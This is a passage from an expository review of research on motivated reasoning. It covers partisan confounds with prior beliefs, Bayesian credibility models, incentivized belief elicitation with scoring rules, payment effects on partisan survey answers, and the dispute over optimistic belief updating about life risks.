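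In Britain, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024), in *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, showed each subject two fictitious studies, one in which stricter regulations reduced carbon emissions and one in which they increased them. In two samples, of 556 and 1,198 people, subjects tended to read the studies in line with their existing attitude to such regulations. Numeracy did not affect this tendency, but more numerate people were better at noticing that the two studies had opposite results. Hutmacher and his colleagues use "motivated reasoning" for any reading that fits a prior attitude, and such a reading could also come from confirmation bias. To measure attitudes, they asked whether governments should impose stricter regulations, and someone may say yes because she expects them to work.

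### What changes along with the conclusion

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that both designs often fail to isolate a political motive. Random assignment makes the groups alike before they see the evidence, but it does not ensure that the experimenter has changed only one thing. A result that suits a subject's politics usually also fits what she already believed, so swapping the conclusion changes both its political appeal and its fit with her prior beliefs. These experiments therefore violate what statisticians call *excludability*, the requirement that the treatment work only through the intended route.

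A calculation shows how large the problem could be. Suppose 80 per cent of Democrats and 20 per cent of Republicans expect a handgun ban to reduce crime. Suppose also that people in both parties get the problem right 60 per cent of the time when the answer is what they expected and 30 per cent of the time when it is not. If the numbers show that crime fell, the share of each party that gets the answer right is

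- Democrats: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54 per cent
- Republicans: 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 30 = 36 per cent

The parties differ by 18 points even though party loyalty does not affect how anyone reads the table. The skin-cream version does not help rule out a gap of this kind, because Democrats and Republicans have no reason to hold different expectations about a skin cream.

One of Kahan's results suggests that expectations matter. Subjects with average politics and numeracy were 26 points more likely to get the answer right when the numbers showed that crime had risen. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this. They suggested that many people in both parties expected the ban to fail, and cited earlier research in which prior beliefs had made people more likely to fall for misleading shortcuts. If a shared expectation can produce a 26-point difference, different expectations could account for at least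 part of the gap between the parties.

Expectations could also explain why the gap grew with numeracy. Suppose a Democrat thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a study of a handgun ban will show a fall in crime, and knows that her first impression of a table like this is right 70 per cent of the time. If her first impression is that crime fell, the probability that she has read the table correctly is 0.56/(0.56 + 0.06), or 90 per cent. If her first impression is that crime rose, it is 0.14/(0.14 + 0.24), or 37 per cent. She therefore has much more reason to check her answer when it surprises her. Only a numerate person will find a mistake by checking, so numerate people with different expectations will differ more in their answers than less numerate people will. Someone who cared only about getting the answer right could therefore behave as Kahan and colleagues describe.

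This defence is limited because, as Baker and colleagues point out, subjects had to say what the numbers showed, not what they believed about the world. A person who correctly works out that crime rose in the table, but answers that it fell because she still believes that bans work, has not followed the instructions. But research by Deanna Kuhn suggests that people find it hard to separate what the evidence shows from what they believe. If so, their mistake comes from what they believe, and they need not want the belief to be true.

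### Party endorsements and credibility

A party label also changes more than a motive. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, offer three explanations for why a voter might support a climate policy more when her own party sponsors it:

- She infers from the label what the policy is likely to contain.
- She wants to agree with her party, and this affects how she judges the policy.
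- Her opinion has not changed, but she says it has in order to support her party.

Only the second is motivated reasoning. The first could be a sensible use of information, especially for someone who knows little about the policy.

Bolsen and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by changing what people were trying to do. They described a 2007 US energy law and told some people that Democrats endorsed it, some that Republicans did, and others nothing about endorsements. They asked some people to be ready to justify their position on the law, which encourages accuracy, and others to be ready to justify their party affiliation. The endorsements had no effect on people given the accuracy prompt. Everyone else supported the law if their own party endorsed it and opposed it if the other party did.

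Druckman and McGrath consider this one of the few studies to manipulate people's goals directly, but they warn that asking people to justify their party affiliation may have encouraged them to cheer for their party. The accuracy prompt may also have made people read the description of the law more carefully, and people who have read the details have less need for a party label as a guide. The label's effect would then disappear even if people had only ever used it as information.

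The main argument of Druckman and McGrath concerns how people judge credibility. They describe a belief as a best guess together with a degree of uncertainty. In the standard version of this model, a person who receives a report revises her guess by the rule

new guess = old guess + *w* × (reported value − old guess)

where *w* is the uncertainty of the old guess divided by the total uncertainty of the guess and the report, with uncertainty measured as a variance. Suppose two people think that human activity has caused 40 per cent of global warming, and a report puts the figure at 100 per cent. One of them trusts the report as much as her own guess, so *w* is 1/2 and she moves to 70 per cent. The other thinks the report's variance is nine times that of her guess, so *w* is 1/10 and she moves only to 46 per cent. They had the same prior, read the same report and may both have wanted only the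 truth.

Druckman and McGrath apply this to several experiments on climate change. In one, a message about the scientific consensus made Democrats, and Republicans who knew little about politics or science, more likely to believe that humans cause climate change, but it did not change the beliefs of knowledgeable Republicans. They may have resisted an unwelcome message, or they may have trusted climate scientists less. In another, Zhou showed Republicans eight messages in favour of government action, and three of them reduced support for it. Even this may be reasonable if the readers thought the speaker was addressing people with opposite interests, since advice that helps those people may harm the readers.

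The two explanations call for different responses. Someone who resists a message because of a motive will keep resisting it until the motive changes, whereas someone who doubts the source needs evidence from a source she trusts. Druckman and McGrath claim that most existing studies cannot detect directional reasoning about climate change, not that such reasoning is rare.

Their dividing line between the two is too strict because it counts a reader as directional if her prior belief on the question affects how credible she finds the report. The earlier calculation about trust showed that this effect can be rational without any motive, so even direct evidence of it would not establish a motive.

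### Kahan's test of political motives

Kahan agrees that many popular designs are invalid. He argues that it proves little when partisans keep their opinions after reading evidence against them, because they may have given the evidence its full weight but started with strong priors, or they may have already taken the same arguments into account. In his own test, he examines the likelihood ratio, which is the weight a person gives the new evidence. He defines reasoning as politically motivated if that weight depends on whether the evidence fits the position of the person's political group, rather than her own prior.

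Outcome switching seems well suited to this test because the experimenter can ask people directly how strong the evidence is. Two people with different priors can still agree about the strength of a study. If they begin to disagree when the experimenter reverses its conclusion, Kahan would say that political identity has changed the weight they give the study.

This does not answer the objection, because priors can legitimately influence the weight people give the evidence when its reliability is uncertain, as it is in nearly all of these experiments. Reversing the conclusion changes how well the evidence fits each person's prior, so even an unmotivated person should then weigh it differently.

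Kahan also argues that if political identity directly affects how people weigh evidence, partisans should disagree even about new issues on which they have no real priors, which confirmation bias would not predict. An experiment he published in 2013 comes close to such a case, and *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) describes it in detail. Subjects took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems with tempting wrong answers, which the experimenter described as a test of open-minded and reflective thinking. Some then read that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and others read that climate sceptics do. People on the left considered the test more valid when they read that those who accept climate change score higher, and people on the right when they read that sceptics do. The difference was largest among subjects who had scored highest on the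 test.

Few subjects can have had a prior opinion about the validity of this test, but many probably had one about whether climate sceptics are open-minded. Someone who thinks sceptics are not open-minded has a reason to doubt a test on which they do well, just as a teacher would doubt an exam that her weakest pupils passed and her best pupils failed. Using a new issue removes prior beliefs about the issue itself but not beliefs about related matters, which also differ between parties. Kahan's experiment rules out the simplest explanation based on priors, in which people agree about the evidence and only start from different beliefs, but it does not fully answer the objection of Tappin and his colleagues.

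### Adjusting for measured priors

Another response is to measure what people believe beforehand and compare partisans who believe the same thing. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand did this in their 2021 correlational work on cognitive sophistication, mentioned earlier. In *Reasoning about climate change*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook added an experiment. They thought if people use reasoning to defend their party, preventing them from reasoning should reduce partisan bias.

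In two studies, 1,007 and 1,266 Americans rated six arguments about climate change from 0 to 100, three for human-caused climate change and three against. Some people had 28 seconds for each argument and had to remember a pattern of dots while they read. The others could take as long as they liked. The researchers measured prior beliefs by asking whether human activity changes the climate, and in the second study also how serious the risk is. These beliefs were only moderately correlated with party (0.34 and 0.44), so there were enough Republicans who accepted climate change to compare with those who did not.

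Time to think made people's ratings fit their prior beliefs more closely. Compared with having to hurry, thinking freely raised agreement with arguments against climate change by about 14 points among Republicans who denied it and lowered agreement by about 6 points among Republicans who accepted it. Once the model included prior beliefs, the estimated effect of thinking on partisan bias was close to 1 point in each study and could not be distinguished from zero. The corresponding estimates for prior beliefs were 16 and 14 points.

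The reported significance levels imply margins of error of roughly 7 and 9 points around the estimates for party, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected. Thinking made no difference to ratings of the arguments for climate change, perhaps because people already knew them. Party still predicted the ratings after the adjustment, clearly in the first study and with borderline significance in the second. The studies are therefore evidence against the idea that people reason in order to protect their party, but party may still influence judgment in other ways.

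*Bayesian or biased?* reports a different adjustment, which uses each person's prior to calculate what they ought to believe after new evidence. In the first of its two studies, 501 Americans judged how likely it was that each of 16 political statements was true. Half the statements favoured each party, and half were true. After each judgment, subjects saw the word TRUE or FALSE, knowing that this signal was right with probability 2/3, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 2. Someone who had given a statement a probability of 40 per cent should have moved to 57 per cent after TRUE and to 25 per cent after FALSE. After all 16, subjects judged the statements again without a reminder of their earlier answers or the signals.

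Tappin and colleagues found little evidence that people who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test departed from these figures in a more partisan way, and such people were closer to the correct figures. The study's results may differ from Kahan's partly because it measured beliefs instead of opinions about the evidence. Tappin and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment in which Kunda showed people research that linked heavy coffee drinking to a disease in women. Women who drank a lot of it criticized the research more than others did, but still raised their estimates of their own risk substantially. However, the calculation in *Bayesian or biased?* starts from whatever prior the subject reports, so it cannot detect a distorted prior.

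Adjusting for priors can fail in two opposite ways. The handgun ban example, where expectations alone produced an 18-point gap, illustrates both. If the experimenter knew each person's real expectation, the gap would vanish when she compared Democrats and Republicans with the same expectation. But suppose one in five people in each party gives a survey answer that does not match their real expectation. Among people who *say* they expect the ban to reduce crime, 94 per cent of the Democrats really do, but only 50 per cent of the Republicans. The Democrats in this group will get the problem right 58 per cent of the time and the Republicans 45 per cent. A 13-point gap remains after the adjustment, and the experimenter would probably attribute it to a political motive.

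Survey questions often measure prior beliefs crudely. Bago and his colleagues used one or two questions, each with four possible answers, and did not ask how much people trusted scientists. The party effect that remained in their studies may reflect either a motive or beliefs that these questions missed. The same doubt applies to Celniker and Ditto's finding that wanting a policy mattered in addition to believing that it worked.

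The adjustment can also fail in the opposite way, by removing the motive's own effect, as the Cultural Cognition Project warns. If most Democrats expect the ban to reduce crime because they want to agree with other Democrats, the motive causes the whole 18-point gap, but an experimenter who adjusts for expectations will find no gap. Bago and his colleagues acknowledge that party identity may have shaped the beliefs they measured, for instance through the news people chose to follow. More precise questions would not solve this problem, because the adjustment removes more of the motive's effect when the experimenter more accurately measures a prior that came from that motive.

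## Paying people to report what they believe

Adjusting for prior beliefs works only if people report those beliefs truthfully, and they may not when a question touches on politics. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) give an example from the American National Election Study in *You Cannot be Serious*. In 1988, at the end of Ronald Reagan's second term, respondents were asked whether unemployment had got better or worse since 1980. It had fallen from 7.1 to 5.5 per cent. More than 80 per cent of strong Republicans said it had got better, but only about 30 per cent of strong Democrats did.

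Some of those Democrats may have believed that unemployment had not fallen, while others may have known that it had but did not want to give a Republican president the credit. The second group's answers would be *expressive responding*, which means reporting something one does not believe in order to show loyalty or feeling. Respondents lose no money by doing this in an ordinary survey. *Incentivized elicitation* asks for a belief under a payment rule that rewards accurate reports, so expressive responding can reduce their payment.

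### How a payment rule can make honesty the best answer

Some obvious payment rules reward exaggeration. Suppose an experimenter asks for the probability *p* that a claim is true, then pays *p* dollars if it is true and 1 − *p* dollars if it is false. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 can expect 58 cents (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 dollars) if she reports 0.7, but 70 cents if she reports 1.

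The *quadratic scoring rule* removes this temptation by penalizing the square of the error. It pays 1 − (1 − p)² if the claim is true and 1 − p² if it is false. If her real belief is *b*, her expected payment is

b[1 − (1 − p)²] + (1 − b)(1 − p²) = 1 − b(1 − b) − (p − b)²

Her report affects only the last term, which is zero when *p* equals *b*. She therefore does best by reporting what she believes, whatever that is, and a false report costs her the square of the difference between *p* and *b*.

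If she believes 0.7 and reports 0.7, she receives 0.91 if the claim is true and 0.51 if it is false, an average of 0.79. If she reports 0.9, she receives 0.99 or 0.19, an average of 0.75. The exaggeration costs her 0.04 on average, which is the square of the 0.2 gap between her report and her belief. If the highest possible payment is $8, that is 32 cents. Reporting 0.75 would cost her only 2 cents.

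### Risk aversion and payment in lottery chances

This calculation assumes that she cares only about her average payment. A risk-averse person will accept a lower average payment to make the outcome less uncertain, which she can do by reporting a probability closer to 0.5. A report of exactly 0.5 guarantees her 0.75 whether the claim is true or false. For example, if her satisfaction grows with the square root of the money, she does best to report 0.65 when she believes 0.7, and 0.83 when she believes 0.9. Her caution about money would lead the experimenter to underestimate her confidence in the claim.

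Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, proposed paying people in chances to win a fixed prize instead. The computer calculates the squared error of the report, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and awards the prize if the squared error is smaller than that number. Someone who reports 0.9 for a true claim has a squared error of 0.01, so she wins 99 per cent of the time. This turns the quadratic rule's payments into probabilities of winning. Since she gets either the prize or nothing, her report can affect only her overall chance of winning, and she should maximize that chance however she feels about risk.

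Hossain and Okui had the same people use both rules and found that their reports were closer to the true probability under this rule than under the quadratic rule. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, tested each rule on a different group of people and reached the same result.

The *price-list method* also pays in chances to win a prize. In each row of a list, the subject chooses between a bet that pays $8 if the claim is true and a lottery that pays $8 with a stated probability. That probability rises from 0 per cent in the first row to 100 per cent in the last. Someone who believes the claim has a 70 per cent chance of being true should take the bet until the lottery offers more than 70 per cent, so the row where she switches shows her belief. The computer picks one row at random and pays her according to her choice in that row, so she has no reason to choose the worse option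 in any row.

A false report reduces her chance of winning even less under this method. If she waits until 90 per cent to switch, she makes the wrong choice in a fifth of the rows, and each wrong choice lowers her chance of winning by 10 percentage points on average. Her overall chance falls by 2 points, compared with 4 points for the same false report under the binarized rule.

### What subjects do when they see the incentives

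The binarized rule became the preferred method among experimental economists. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested it on a question to which every subject knew the answer. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance, such as 8 in 10, that a random draw would pick a red urn rather than a blue one, and then asked for the chance that it had picked the red one. All the students learned that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning $8, but Danz and colleagues varied what else each group of about 60 learned about the payment.

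| What subjects learned about the payment | False reports, all questions | False reports when the true chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of winning for any report they considered | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A verbal description of the rule, without the chances | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only that accuracy was best | 21.7% | 20.3% |

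People who saw the chances of winning gave false reports about twice as often as people who knew only that accuracy was best. The calculator, which let people check that honesty gave them the best overall chance, seems to have reduced false reports, but they remained more common than in the group that saw no figures. Among people who saw the chances, 85 per cent gave at least one false answer in ten rounds, and the average false answer was 17 percentage points from the truth. When the true chance was not 50 per cent, 54 per cent of their false answers lay between the truth and 50 per cent, and 33 per cent lay between the truth and the nearer extreme. This pull toward the middle disappeared in the group that knew only that accuracy was best.

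The table of chances makes a false report look attractive, even though it lowers the overall chance of winning. Someone who knows that the chance of red is 80 per cent can report 70 per cent instead. Her chance of winning then falls from 96 to 91 per cent if the urn is red and rises from 36 to 51 per cent if it is blue. The gain is larger than the loss, but red is four times as likely, so her overall chance falls from 84 to 83 per cent. Some students said they had kept to 50 per cent because it gave them a 75 per cent chance of winning whichever urn it was. Risk aversion, measured separately, did not predict who made false reports.

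Another group started without the figures but learned after each round how likely their answers had made them to win. Their rate of false reports rose from 22 per cent in the first two rounds to 34 per cent in the last two. Danz and colleagues also asked 162 people to choose among the pairs of lotteries that the rule offers, without mentioning beliefs. Most did not pick the pair with the highest overall chance of winning.

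In research on motivated reasoning, a tendency to report beliefs closer to 50 per cent can look like a bias in updating. Danz and colleagues estimate that when the true chance was 20 or 80 per cent, reports moved on average 29 per cent of the way to 50 per cent. Suppose a subject believes a welcome claim with probability 0.8 and sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. Her belief should rise to 0.94 if the evidence is favourable, or fall to 0.5 if it is equally strong but unfavourable. If she updates perfectly but moves every report 29 per cent of the way to 0.5, she reports 0.71 at first, and then 0.81 or 0.50. An experimenter working backwards from these reports would conclude that she had given the favourable evidence a ratio of 1.8 and the unfavourable evidence a ratio of 2.5.

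She would seem to show *conservatism*, which means updating less than Bayes' rule requires whichever way the evidence points. She would also seem to be a pessimist who takes bad news more seriously than good. If she had started at 0.2, the two ratios would be reversed and she would look like an optimist, because the apparent motive comes entirely from how she fills in the payment form.

The same distortion can hide a real difference between groups. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier study in which men were more confident than women of winning a mental arithmetic tournament. When participants did not see the figures for the payment rule, men rated their probability of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women with the same performance did. The gap was 4 points among participants who saw the figures, and could have been due to chance.

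Other payment rules have similar problems. Danz and colleagues found that explaining the incentives also increased false reports under the quadratic rule, from 25.6 to 39.2 per cent. *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Sun, 2022) found an increase under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, which is related to the price list but has subjects state their switching point directly. Sun attributed the increase to misunderstanding, since people spent as long on the task whether or not they knew the incentives. A review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports.

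These results do not mean that unpaid answers are better. In the urn experiment, only the payment rule gave people a reason to misreport, whereas a partisan in an ordinary survey has a reason even without payment. The 2022 paper cites several earlier comparisons in which paid reports were more accurate than unpaid ones. According to *When Talk Isn't Cheap* (Rholes and Wabitsch, 2026), Drobot and colleagues (2025) found that paying for accuracy substantially reduced errors and disagreement in people's inflation forecasts.

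Danz and colleagues suggest asking less precise questions, because experimenters can then make the reward for honesty larger and easier to see. An experimenter could pay people for naming the most likely outcome, or ask only whether they think an outcome's probability is above 30 per cent. Some experiments ask for a median, the number that a person thinks is as likely to be too high as too low. But the answers may be too imprecise to compare with what Bayes' rule requires.

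### Partisan answers that change when money is at stake

Political researchers use payment most directly to measure how much of the disagreement in surveys is expressive. In 2004 and 2008, Prior, Sood and Khanna asked national samples of 618 and 1,511 Americans five factual questions each, such as the unemployment rate, the size of the federal debt and the share of people without health insurance. In 2004 they offered a random subset $1 for each correct answer. In 2008 they offered a third of the sample $2 for each correct answer and showed another third a message asking them to be as accurate as they could. Time limits on each question made it harder to look up the answers.

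Both the money and the message significantly reduced the gap between Republicans and Democrats. An earlier abstract of the paper, which Washington Monthly published, put the reduction at about half. The hedging that Danz and colleagues found is unlikely to explain the smaller gap, because a fixed sum for a correct answer gives people no way to reduce their risk by answering in the middle.

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, studied the same problem with a model in which people weigh the pleasure of cheering for their party against payments for correct answers and for "don't know". Paying for "don't know" matters because someone who earns money only for correct answers should always guess, and party loyalty may guide the guess. If a correct answer pays $1 and "don't know" pays 20 cents, someone who sees only a 10 per cent chance that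 her best guess is right will earn more on average by saying she doesn't know. Prior and his colleagues describe the findings of Bullock's group as broadly consistent with their own.

The size of the effect depends on the subject. Rholes and Wabitsch cite a 2021 study by Peterson and Iyengar in which payment reduced partisan disagreement by a third on topics that included climate change, firearm sales and voter fraud. In their own experiment, they asked Americans to forecast inflation over the coming year. They surveyed 1,000 people in September 2024 and 1,017 in March 2025, after the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican. About half of the second group had also taken part in the first survey. Among people whose pay did not depend on accuracy, the average forecast rose from 1.7 to 11.6 per cent for Democrats and fell from 6.0 to −2.1 per cent for Republicans.

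People would produce such a reversal if they were cheering for their party, but also if they honestly believed that their party manages the economy better. To tell these apart, Rholes and Wabitsch offered some people up to $10, payable a year later, depending on how close their forecast came to actual inflation. The others received a fixed $4, also a year later. Paying for accuracy reduced the difference between the forecast distributions of the two parties' supporters by about 70 per cent. Their average forecasts no longer differed significantly, although the distributions still did.

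Rholes and Wabitsch attribute most of the original gap to "cheap talk", their term for expressive responding. They interpret the rest as a sign of motivated beliefs, because it was concentrated among people who were pessimistic about the economy and among those whose party was out of power. The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker, because differing priors could produce the same result. Pessimism about the economy may be a reason to expect high inflation, and people whose party has lost power may sincerely think the new government will make mistakes.

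### Payment can also change the belief

The conclusion about expressive responding assumes that payment affects only what people say. It can also affect how they think. In their theory of survey answers, Prior, Sood and Khanna describe three points at which an accuracy motive could reduce partisan bias:

- A person who wants to be accurate keeps searching her memory after she finds a fact that flatters her party.
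- If she finds no relevant fact, she relies less on shortcuts such as assuming that unemployment must be high because the other party is in power.
- If she finds an unwelcome fact, she reports it.

Payment reveals an existing belief only at the last of these points. At the other two, it helps her form a more accurate belief than she otherwise would have. The abrupt fall in partisan gaps may therefore come partly from people who were sincerely mistaken until payment gave them a reason to think. The written appeal to be accurate also narrowed the gap, but this doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because the appeal could have made people either more candid or more careful.

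Scoring rules reward careful thought as well as honesty. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, analyse an expert who must predict whether a biased coin will land heads, and who can pay to flip it as often as she likes first. All the rules they consider make it best for her to report her true estimate, but some give her more reason than others to improve it. Under the quadratic rule, with a maximum payment of 1, someone who honestly reports 0.5 earns 0.75. If some effort would move her estimate to either 0.9 or 0.1, she can expect to earn 0.91, so the effort is worth 16 per cent of the maximum payment.

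Payment may also reduce motivated reasoning. In Little's model of belief as a compromise between accuracy and pleasure, making accuracy *k* times as important changes the factor by which a wish multiplies the odds from e^v to e^(v/k). A wish that doubled the odds without payment would multiply them by 1.41 if payment made accuracy twice as important, and by 1.07 if ten times as important. Payment would then shrink a partisan gap that came entirely from motivated reasoning, just as it would shrink one that came from expressive responding. Attributing the whole reduction to expressive responding would understate how much motivated reasoning occurs without payment.

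The timing of the offer could help separate these effects. In the simulated murder trial described earlier, an accuracy instruction changed people's judgments only if they heard it before the evidence. An experimenter could announce the payment to some people before they see the evidence and to others afterwards. A late offer cannot change how people first took in the evidence, so a difference between the groups would show that the early offer had changed their reasoning as they took it in. If both offers reduced the gap equally, candour would be a better explanation, though the late offer might also lead people to search their memories more fairly.

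### Paying for a prior and a posterior

To compare a person's change of mind with Bayes' rule, an experiment must measure her belief before and after she sees the evidence. Expressive responding can distort either report, and if it distorts them differently, the difference looks like an update. Suppose a Democrat expects inflation of 4 per cent under a Republican president but says 10 per cent to express her disapproval. She then sees an official forecast of 3 per cent, and the experimenter pays her for an accurate second answer. If she honestly says 3.5 per cent, her forecast seems to have fallen by 6.5 points, although her belief has fallen by only half a point.

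Rholes and Wabitsch designed their experiment to detect this problem. All participants forecast inflation, saw the projections of the committee that sets US interest rates, and forecast inflation again. One randomly chosen group could earn money for accuracy on the first forecast, another on the second, and a third on one of the two, without knowing which. This prevented members of the third group from using one answer to insure against a mistake in the other. A fourth group received the fixed fee.

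In the fixed-fee group, Democrats and Republicans appeared to learn differently from the same projections. Paying for accuracy removed most of this difference, mainly because it led Democrats to change their forecasts less. An experimenter who offered only a fixed fee would therefore have overstated the partisan bias in updating.

Rholes and Wabitsch treat different responses to the same information as a sign of motivated reasoning, arguing that earlier exposure to different news should affect only people's starting beliefs. But such exposure can also change how far people trust a source. In the same surveys, Democrats trusted the US central bank more than Republicans did after the change of president, so they would have had reason to give its projections more weight even if they had no wish for inflation to be high or low. Paying for both forecasts makes the update easier to measure, but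 it does not show what likelihood ratio each person should have used.

### What an honest report leaves open

Paying for correct answers rewards people for matching whatever the experimenter uses to decide who is right. Rholes and Wabitsch compared forecasts with the official measure of inflation, and Prior and his colleagues asked about quantities for which the government publishes figures. Someone who believes that the government understates unemployment will earn more by giving the official figure than by giving the one she thinks is true. Payment would then reduce partisan disagreement without revealing what she believes about unemployment.

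She may also have had no belief about it until she was asked. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a 2019 review article, reports that many political scientists accept that people construct survey answers on the spot instead of retrieving well-formed beliefs. If so, the paid and unpaid answers may both be sincere, with neither hiding a "real" belief, and may differ only because people gave them different amounts of thought.

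If a gap remains when people are paid, the payment may have been too small. Under a rule with an $8 prize, someone who believes 0.7 and reports 0.9 gives up 32 cents, which she may be willing to pay to support her party. Someone whose wish has changed her belief does not know that she is losing money. If the evidence supports 0.5 and she has come to believe 0.67, she loses about 22 cents on average.

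Experimenters could investigate this by varying the payment. If the gap keeps shrinking as the payment rises, the smaller payments had not eliminated all the expressive responding or careless thinking. If it stops shrinking, the remaining disagreement is more likely to be sincere. The experiments described here don't allow that comparison. Prior and his colleagues offered both $1 and $2, but in different years and with partly different questions.

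A sincere report of a belief does not show where the belief came from. In the earlier example, one person's wish doubled her odds and the other person started at 2:1, but both sincerely believe the claim with probability 2/3. Under the quadratic rule, the binarized rule or a price list, each does best by reporting 2/3, and a larger prize does not change that.

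## Optimistic updating about life risks and the dispute over its measurement

People may sincerely report a belief that they reached by taking good news more seriously than bad. Psychologists and neuroscientists often look for this distortion by asking about misfortunes such as cancer and burglary. Nearly everyone hopes to avoid these, so the experimenter does not have to use people's politics to infer what they want.

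### The belief update task

Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, put 19 people aged 19 to 27 in a brain scanner and asked them about 80 adverse events, including robbery and Alzheimer's disease. For each event, subjects estimated the chance that it would happen to them and then saw the average rate for people in similar circumstances. In a second session, they estimated their chances again. This method became known as the *belief update task*.

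In the paper's illustration, someone who puts her chance of cancer at 40 per cent learns that the average is 30 per cent and lowers her estimate to 31. Someone else starts at 10 per cent, so the same average is bad news for him, and he raises his estimate only to 14. The *estimation error* is the difference between the first estimate and the average, 10 points for her and 20 for him. The *update* is the difference between the first and second estimates, 9 points for her and 4 for him.

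Fifteen of the 19 subjects updated more, on average, after good news than after bad. Sharot and her colleagues also calculated how closely each subject's updates followed the errors. Each extra point of error went with 0.72 points of updating after good news and 0.33 points after bad news, and all 19 subjects showed a difference in this direction.

The experimenters ruled out several simple explanations. Subjects remembered good and bad news equally well. In half the trials they estimated the chance that the event would *not* happen, so a habit of responding differently to high and low numbers could not explain the result. All the rates lay between 10 and 70 per cent, and subjects could give only answers from 3 to 77 per cent, which left as much room to overestimate as to underestimate.

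The scans showed that activity in the right inferior frontal gyrus tracked bad-news errors less closely in people who scored high on a test of optimism. Sharot and colleagues suggested that a motive to take the most rewarding view of the future weakens the brain's response to such errors. But a person's brain might also respond less to an average that she had good reason to think did not apply to her.

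### What an average implies for one person

The task treats two people with the same error as if they had received equally strong news. This would be right if they knew nothing about themselves that set them apart from the average person, but most people do. Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argued that researchers should compare updates with what Bayes' rule requires. Their method needs one more number from each subject, an estimate of the average person's risk. The calculation has two steps:

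personal likelihood ratio = odds of own estimate ÷ odds of estimate for the average person

correct new odds = odds of the rate shown × personal likelihood ratio

Suppose two people each put their chance of being burgled at 20 per cent, and then learn that the average is 30 per cent. The first has no special information and had thought the average was 20 per cent. The ratio of her own odds to the average person's is 1, so she should move to 30 per cent. The second had thought the average was 25 per cent, but he lives on the tenth floor of a guarded building. His own odds are 1:4 and his odds for the average person are 1:3, a ratio of 0.75. His new odds should be 3/7 × 0.75, a probability of about 24 per cent. Both have an error of 10 points, but she should update by 10 points and he by about 4. To a researcher who considered only the error, he would seem to be resisting bad news.

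### How unbiased people can look optimistic

Shah and colleagues concluded that the reported asymmetry is a statistical artifact, as Harris, Shah and colleagues (2013) had argued in *Autism, optimism and positive events*. One problem is that the task can misclassify good news as bad. The three people below are all perfect Bayesians. Each knows something about herself that halves her odds of a certain illness, and each learns that the average risk is 30 per cent.

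| Thought the average was | First estimate for herself | New estimate | How the task sorts the news | Update score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11.1% | 17.6% | Bad | +6.5 |
| 40% | 25.0% | 17.6% | Bad | −7.4 |
| 60% | 42.9% | 17.6% | Good | +25.2 |

The woman in the middle row has received good news, because the illness is rarer than she thought. It counts as bad news in the task because 30 per cent is higher than her estimate for herself. When she sensibly lowers that estimate, she gets a negative score for moving away from the average. The bad-news scores average about −0.4 and the good-news score is 25.2, although none of the three people engaged in wishful thinking.

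Shah and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind with 52 imaginary Bayesians and an event with a 30 per cent rate. Most of the Bayesians had ratios below 1, which made the group appear optimistic. Ratios above 1 would have made it appear pessimistic.

A bounded scale can make people look optimistic when most of the misfortunes they are asked about are rare. Suppose a misfortune has a rate of 20 per cent and people's first estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Those who guess too high are wrong by 40 points on average, and those who guess too low are wrong by only 10. If everyone then moves halfway to the true rate, good news produces an average update of 20 points and bad news an update of 5. For a pleasant event with the same rate, it is bad news that the rate is lower than expected, so the same people look pessimistic. Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* describes the rarity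 of misfortunes as this account's main explanation for the apparent optimism.

Inconsistent answers can have a similar effect. Suppose someone's settled view is that she has a 10 per cent chance of an illness. Her answers can stray further above 10 than below it, so she says 5 per cent three times in four and 25 per cent otherwise. She is told that the average rate is 15 per cent and ignores it. If she first said 5, the average counts as bad news, and her next answer is 5 points higher on average. If she first said 25, it counts as good news, and her next answer is 15 points lower on average. She appears to learn three times as much from good news, even though the estimation error is 10 points in both cases.

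Researchers had already disagreed about how rare events affect an older measure of optimism, which asks people to compare their own risk with the average person's. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* describes an analysis by Harris and Hahn in which a population of unbiased people seems optimistic on this measure. If a disease strikes a few people at high risk, most others can correctly say that their own risk is below average, much like the accident-free drivers discussed earlier.

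Shah and colleagues analysed five experiments of their own by several methods and found no evidence of optimistic updating. However, they thought that no reliable test existed and that every available method had important weaknesses.

### Garrett and Sharot's reply

Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, answered that the known artifacts were too small to explain the results or would have biased them in the opposite direction. In two earlier studies, researchers had asked people to estimate the average risk as well as their own, then sorted the news by whether the true average was better or worse than people's estimate of it. This sorting corrects the mistake in the middle row of the table. Few trials changed category, and people still updated more on good news than on bad.

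In one of those studies, *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* (2014), Garrett and Sharot themselves also found an asymmetry in how people revised their estimates of the *average* risk, but concluded that prior beliefs could account for it. The asymmetry in how people revised estimates of their own risk remained under different definitions of good news.

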